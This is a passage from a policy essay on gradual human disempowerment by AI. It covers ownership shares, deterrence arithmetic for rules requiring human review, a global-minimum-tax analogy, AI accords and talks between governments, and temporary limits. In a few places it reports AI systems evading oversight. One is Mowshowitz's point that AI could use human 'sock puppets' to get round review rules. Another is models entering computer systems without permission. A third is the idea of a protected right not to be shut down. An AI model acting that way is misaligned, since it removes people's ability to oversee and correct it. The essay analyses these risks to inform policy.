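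The speed of the decline depends on how much value owners lose. Suppose people own everything at first. Each time the economy doubles, they keep a fixed fraction *c* of the growth from their capital, and AI systems get the rest, plus all the growth from what they already own. People's share of total wealth is then multiplied by (1 + *c*) ÷ 2 with each doubling.

| Part of the growth that people keep | Their share after 5 doublings | Their share after 10 doublings |
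|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 50% | 24% | 6% |

Millidge thinks existing owners probably kept less than half of the value in past periods of growth. If so, the bottom row applies, and people would lose most of their share within five doublings. But if they kept 99 per cent, the loss would be slow even in an economy that doubled every few years.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that today's inequality would become permanent, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and existing fortunes would all grow at the same rate. On this view, a government that wanted to spread ownership should do it early, because later effort and talent wouldn't change anyone's position.

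Millidge's first four reasons also assume that someone other than the original owners can accumulate wealth. If the law effectively stopped AI systems from owning assets, any wealth the original owners lost would go to human founders and investors. Humanity would still own everything, although most people's share could shrink. A law could reduce that problem by requiring every new company to issue, say, 10 per cent of its shares to a public fund. The fund would own part of each successful start-up without having to predict which ones would succeed.

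His fifth reason is harder to answer because it concerns control. A public fund with shares in 100,000 companies run by AI systems would rely on those or other AI systems for information about what the companies were doing. It could collect dividends for decades and still have no real influence over what the companies made. Millidge expects that people might be very comfortable during this period and that their political power would outlast their economic power.

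### Jobs from which people can refuse

Neither shares nor subsidised wages make a company or a government depend on people. A wage subsidy keeps people in work by making them as cheap to employ as machines, but the employer can still switch to machines at any time, and the jobs end when the payments do. Publicly paid posts have the same weakness, and they also give the state leverage over the people it employs. A staffing mandate can create some dependence, but not much if the workers are as easy to replace as petrol-station attendants.

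This is a reason to choose the key sectors by what would happen if their workers refused an order, rather than by how many jobs they contain. Subsidising a million shop assistants would cost $50.4 billion a year and could do little to restrain a government. At the same rate, the 1,000 operators required by the earlier limit on armed drones would cost $50.4 million, and a ruler would need their cooperation to turn the drones on a crowd. Judges, election officials and the engineers who run power grids could have similar leverage.

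These posts would need a mandate as well as funding, and the people who held them would need training that made them hard to replace. The posts would do little for the incomes of everyone else, who might still need cash or shares to live on. They would also leave influence with a few thousand people, who might put their own interests ahead of the public's.

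## Evasion, competition between countries and how long the limits could last

A law that reserves posts for people helps only while governments enforce it and legislatures keep it. In proposing limits on AI, Kulveit and colleagues caution that such limits often sacrifice something valuable, that larger sacrifices give people more reason to evade the limits, and that countries that adopt limits alone may fall behind. They conclude that such measures "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", though perhaps useful ones on the way to something more robust.

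How much is lost by requiring human participation varies enormously. A law requiring a human driver in every car would give up Waymo's reduction in serious crashes, whereas reserving judicial appointments for people would sacrifice almost nothing, because there are few of them and they can wait. Evasion and competition between countries become bigger problems as the sacrifice grows. A company has no reason to evade a rule that doesn't disadvantage it, and a country doesn't fall behind by keeping such a rule.

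### When breaking the rule pays

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". A penalty can deter only breaches of the letter, so if the law requires only a signature, it won't stop a bank from having staff sign an AI's refusals without reviewing them.

For breaches of the letter, the usual starting point is a model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

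chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a rule lets only clinicians refuse certain treatment, and an insurer could save $2 million a year by letting software do it instead. If the fine for each year of doing so is $15 million, the insurer will obey if the chance of detection is above 2 ÷ 15, or about 13 per cent. If better software doubles the gain every year, the chance of detection needed to deter the insurer rises to 27 per cent after one year and 53 per cent after two. After three years the gain is $16 million, and the insurer would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught.

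Other penalties remain effective for longer. In the table, the insurer is assumed to have a constant turnover of $1 billion a year and a licence worth $200 million in future profits.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed now | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $15 million | 13% | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| 3% of turnover | 7% | 53% | No chance is enough |
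| Three times the gain | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Loss of licence | 1% | 8% | 32% |

The EU's AI Act combines the first two. For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fine can rise with turnover, big companies can't dismiss it as a trivial expense, but their gain from evasion can rise much faster. The fine no longer deters a company once AI decisions are worth more to it than 3 per cent of turnover.

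A fine of three times the gain still deters evasion however good the software gets, but the gain is hard to calculate. A regulator can work out what an insurer saved on clinicians' wages. It would also have to estimate how much business the insurer won by answering customers faster.

Personal liability works differently, because the manager who decides to break the rule receives only a small part of the gain. If she would earn an extra $50,000 bonus but could lose $1 million in fines and future pay, a 5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter her. Under American law, chief executives who wilfully certify false accounts already face up to 20 years in prison. The law must stop the insurer from reimbursing the manager, and it must hold the manager who sets the caseloads liable, because punishing her would change how the insurer runs its reviews. Punishing the clinician who signs would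 repeat the mistake of the Uber case, in which prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

Loss of a licence looks like the best deterrent in the table, but a regulator may not dare to use it, because closing a large insurer would leave its customers without cover. If the insurer thinks the regulator would revoke its licence in only one case out of 20, the expected cost of getting caught falls from $200 million to $10 million, which is less than the fixed fine. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its right to audit American public companies in 2002, after a conviction for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. A regulator could more credibly withdraw the insurer's permission to use AI, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars. The insurer could then stay open if it still had enough clinicians to do the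 work.

The assumption that the gain from evasion doubles every year is also too pessimistic for some rules. The lender in the earlier example would spend about $16 million a year on careful review, so it can't save more than that by skipping the review. A fine several times that size could deter it for a long time. The gain has no such ceiling where a rule keeps AI out of work that it does much better than people.

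In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that regulators could detect much of the evasion. AI systems could get people to act as "sock puppets" for them, and he expects many to agree. He also thinks most people will be following AI advice anyway, so requiring a human signature would only add delay. Planted errors can expose careless reviewers at a known lender, but they can't reveal a software-run company that has paid someone to pose as its manager.

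### Countries that adopt limits alone

A national law doesn't bind foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the most powerful economies belong to states "where the population is most disempowered". They cite MacInnes and colleagues' argument that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it benefits people.

Suppose two economies start at the same size. One adopts strict limits on AI and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the second is 47 per cent larger. If AI raises the second economy's growth to 10 per cent, it becomes 3.7 times as large as the first and can afford a much bigger army.

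Few limits would harm a country that much. An Illinois clinic that has to employ human therapists competes mainly with other Illinois clinics, which are under the same rule. New Jersey's petrol stations don't compete with foreign ones. Foreign competition matters much more for exporters, and most of all for armed forces. A country that requires one operator for every ten drones would be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy that needs one for every 10,000.

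An agreement between countries would remove the disadvantage, but each country would like to break it while the others comply. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes this problem among organisations that can all switch off their AI systems. The post summarises a research project that four members of Kulveit's group supervised. An organisation that switches off its AI loses ground to one that doesn't, so each would like the others to switch off first, allowing it to overtake them before it switches off its own systems. If they all reason this way, none of them will go first. GideonF adds that AI systems will probably conduct the negotiations, so their attitudes to risk and bargaining could determine whether the parties reach a deal.

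GideonF compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Countries deal with one another for decades, and can restrict trade with a government that breaks its word or withhold technology from it. But they have to notice the breach before it gives the other side a decisive lead.

Mowshowitz thinks coordinating to limit the use of AI would be much harder than coordinating to pause its development. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, while millions of businesses can gain by using them. This is a good reason to put some duties on developers, even when the purpose is to influence deployers.

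### The global minimum tax and its American exception

Governments have faced a similar problem with corporate tax. A country could attract multinational companies by taxing them less than its neighbours did, and the neighbours then had to cut their own rates or lose revenue. In 2021 more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed, through the OECD, on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

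The agreement includes a defence against countries that stay out. If a German group earns $100 million in a tax haven that charges 5 per cent, it pays $5 million there, leaving aside some deductions, and is $10 million short of the minimum. Three rules then apply, in the order given by the accounting firm RSM US.

1. The haven can collect the missing $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
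2. If it doesn't, Germany can collect the money from the parent company, under the income inclusion rule.
3. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it, under the undertaxed profits rule.

The group owes $15 million whatever the haven does. By refusing to take part, the haven would only give $10 million to another government.

The United States objected to foreign governments taxing its companies in this way. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, but dropped it after the G7 agreed in June to exempt American groups. Göbel and Behrens report in *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed* that the 147 countries and jurisdictions then in the OECD's framework accepted the main elements of the arrangement on 5 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the arrangement exempts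 groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that American tax law is robust enough. The exemption is open to other countries with suitable tax systems, but RSM reports that only the United States qualified at the time.

If the group in the example were American, the haven could still collect the $10 million, but no other country could use the two backstop rules. American law taxes some foreign profits but averages them across countries, so high taxes in one place can offset low taxes in another. The haven therefore again has a reason to keep its rate low for American companies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the exemption as mainly a response to American concerns, given partly in return for a renewed commitment to giving domestic top-up taxes priority. Critics cited by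 RegFollower say it exempts powerful multinationals and gives up billions in revenue.

Countries could design a similar backstop for limits on AI. A country that required careful human review of loans could, as a condition of doing business in its market, charge a lender whatever it saved by skipping that review abroad. A lender that saved $15 million a year by rubber-stamping its foreign loans would then owe $15 million at home.

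This would be harder to run than the minimum tax. A tax office can calculate a top-up from company accounts, but it would need inspectors in another country to find out whether anyone there had read the files. The charge would also have no effect on armies, which don't need access to foreign markets. The American exemption suggests a more basic weakness, which is that the countries with the largest AI companies could insist that their own rules were good enough and threaten to retaliate against anyone who disagreed. Countries exempted many of the world's largest companies from the minimum tax only two years after they began applying it in 2024. However, the tax still covers groups based elsewhere, which is more than most attempts at tax coordination have achieved.

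### The White House accord and the talks with China

American policy on AI has so far depended on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control. The companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

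Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry. The direct legal penalty for breaking the accord is therefore zero in Becker's formula. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, might still bring a deception action against a company that falsely claimed to comply.

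According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories told US officials on 3 December that they would set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

The accord mainly concerns cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission. Keeping models out of those systems usefully limits their autonomy and partly fills the gap left by laws that only punish developers after the fact. But none of the accord's four layers requires a person to approve a loan refusal, restricts what an agent may own or buy, or raises a tax. The accord binds developers but not the banks and insurers that use their models.

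The talks with China come closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues, at least on military matters. In September the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

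President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions". In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

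The commitment builds on a narrower one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording is broader but weaker than it sounds, because a person can take part in a decision without being able to veto it. The reported terms also neither define "major" nor provide for inspections. The reported agenda leaves out jobs, ownership and taxes, so the dialogue wouldn't stop either country from automating its economy to get ahead of the other.

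The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. In September, after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kulveit and colleagues expect this reasoning to undermine limits.

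### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate the public. The feedback they describe only makes disempowerment worse. For example, automation makes companies richer, and they spend the money lobbying for more automation. Jedlička says societies also produce feedback that counters disempowerment, through strikes, protest movements and new laws. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He expects that fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

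If Jedlička is right, legislatures may find limits easier to adopt than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Jedlička doesn't draw this conclusion himself. He calls the outcome of such conflicts "indeterminate" and warns that a government that suppresses an uprising may end up stronger for decades.

In his historical examples, resistance to machines had mixed results. When the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. English farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines didn't return on the old scale.

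Jedlička also expects many people to side with AI, including those whose jobs depend on AI companies and those who grow attached to AI companions. He cites an experiment in which children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak. People with such attachments might oppose limits as strongly as displaced workers demand them.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice gradual disempowerment and stop it. They answer that corporate lobbying will work against efforts to stop it, and that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture, which could make it harder for citizens to organise.

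Their argument about dependence suggests another reply, that resistance will weaken. Hollywood's writers won restrictions on AI in 2023 after striking for almost five months, and they succeeded because the studios needed them. A strike achieves little against employers who can readily replace the strikers. Jedlička's critique is therefore more convincing about the next few years than about later decades. The recent laws in Illinois and California fit the critique well, since legislators passed them while therapists, clinicians and other workers still had considerable influence. If that influence is temporary, people who want limits should seek them soon.

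### Whether loyal AI would make limits unnecessary

Some commenters on Mowshowitz's review argue that people could keep their influence through AI. If every AI system accepted correction and did only what its user wanted, more capable AI would make people more capable. Limits would then be unnecessary, and might even weaken the people they were meant to protect.

One of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. AI diplomats representing states in an arms race might negotiate an end to it or invent more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. The author was unsure which would happen and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

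Suppose two banks both want to keep their loan officers, and each has a perfectly loyal AI adviser. Each adviser correctly tells its bank that whichever bank dismisses its officers first will take customers from the other. Both banks dismiss their officers, although neither wanted this outcome and the advice was sound. The advisers could try to negotiate an agreement to keep the officers, but somebody would have to enforce it, and competition law might forbid it. A legal limit solves the problem by binding both banks. Loyal AI could help legislators negotiate and monitor such limits, but the limits would still be needed.

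Loyal AI wouldn't make people equal, either. A borrower whose AI runs on $10 worth of computing power will be at a disadvantage against a bank that spends $10 million, even if both systems are completely loyal. Mowshowitz adds that even obedient AI wouldn't remove the competitive pressure on people to hand over their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully, so they accept that loyal AI would help, but they doubt it would be enough.

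### What to do with the time

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several improvements that people could make while limits hold. Democratic processes could become faster and more representative. Forecasting tools, such as markets in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, could help voters and officials see problems earlier. Statistics offices could measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. Drago and Laine's programme of spreading tools that need human direction could run during the same period.

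The hardest task is to design institutions that would still serve people even after the institutions stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or ways to preserve human values and agency in a whole society of people and machines. They admit that nobody has a compelling vision of such a society. Even an obvious reform like direct democracy could backfire, because it would give voters more power over the state but also expose the state to any shift in culture that AI had caused.

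Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody works out a lasting arrangement and gets governments to adopt it. The chance of this happening while a temporary limit holds is 23 per cent if the limit lasts five years and 40 per cent if it lasts ten. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a temporary limit can be worth having even if it is certain to fail eventually. The chance is zero if nobody does the work, so a legislature that adopts a temporary limit should also fund research into a lasting arrangement.

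A temporary limit can also make the eventual change more abrupt. If the gain from automating a decision doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large after five years. Companies would rush to automate as soon as the limit ended, and the people affected would have less time to adjust than if the change had come slowly. Relaxing the limit in stages would reduce this danger.

### Keeping a temporary limit from lapsing

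Limits with an expiry date are easier to pass, but also much easier to end. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't vote to renew it. Its opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewal, whereas opponents of a limit with no expiry date have to win a vote to repeal it.

A limit also lasts longer if an organised group benefits from it, as train crews do from the two-person rule. Jedlička describes a related effect, path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse because organisations have built their routines and investments around them. If banks design their software, training and contracts around human approval, changing these after a repeal will cost them money.

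Legislators could go further and put a limit in the constitution, but a rule written for today's AI might be badly wrong in 20 years. GideonF warns that if the law gave AI systems a right not to be shut down, protecting that right with a constitutional clause that nobody can amend could make human disempowerment permanent.

A better approach might be to let a limit end only when an institution passes a stated test. The test should measure whether people could take back control, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend. A bank might have to run its lending for a month without AI, with an inspector watching, before its officers could stop approving each loan refusal. The bank would have to repeat the test every year, because the officers' skills would fade with disuse, and the limit would return if the bank failed the test. If the limit ended once AI was as safe as people, it would repeat the weakness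 of the train-crew rule and expire just as people became unnecessary.
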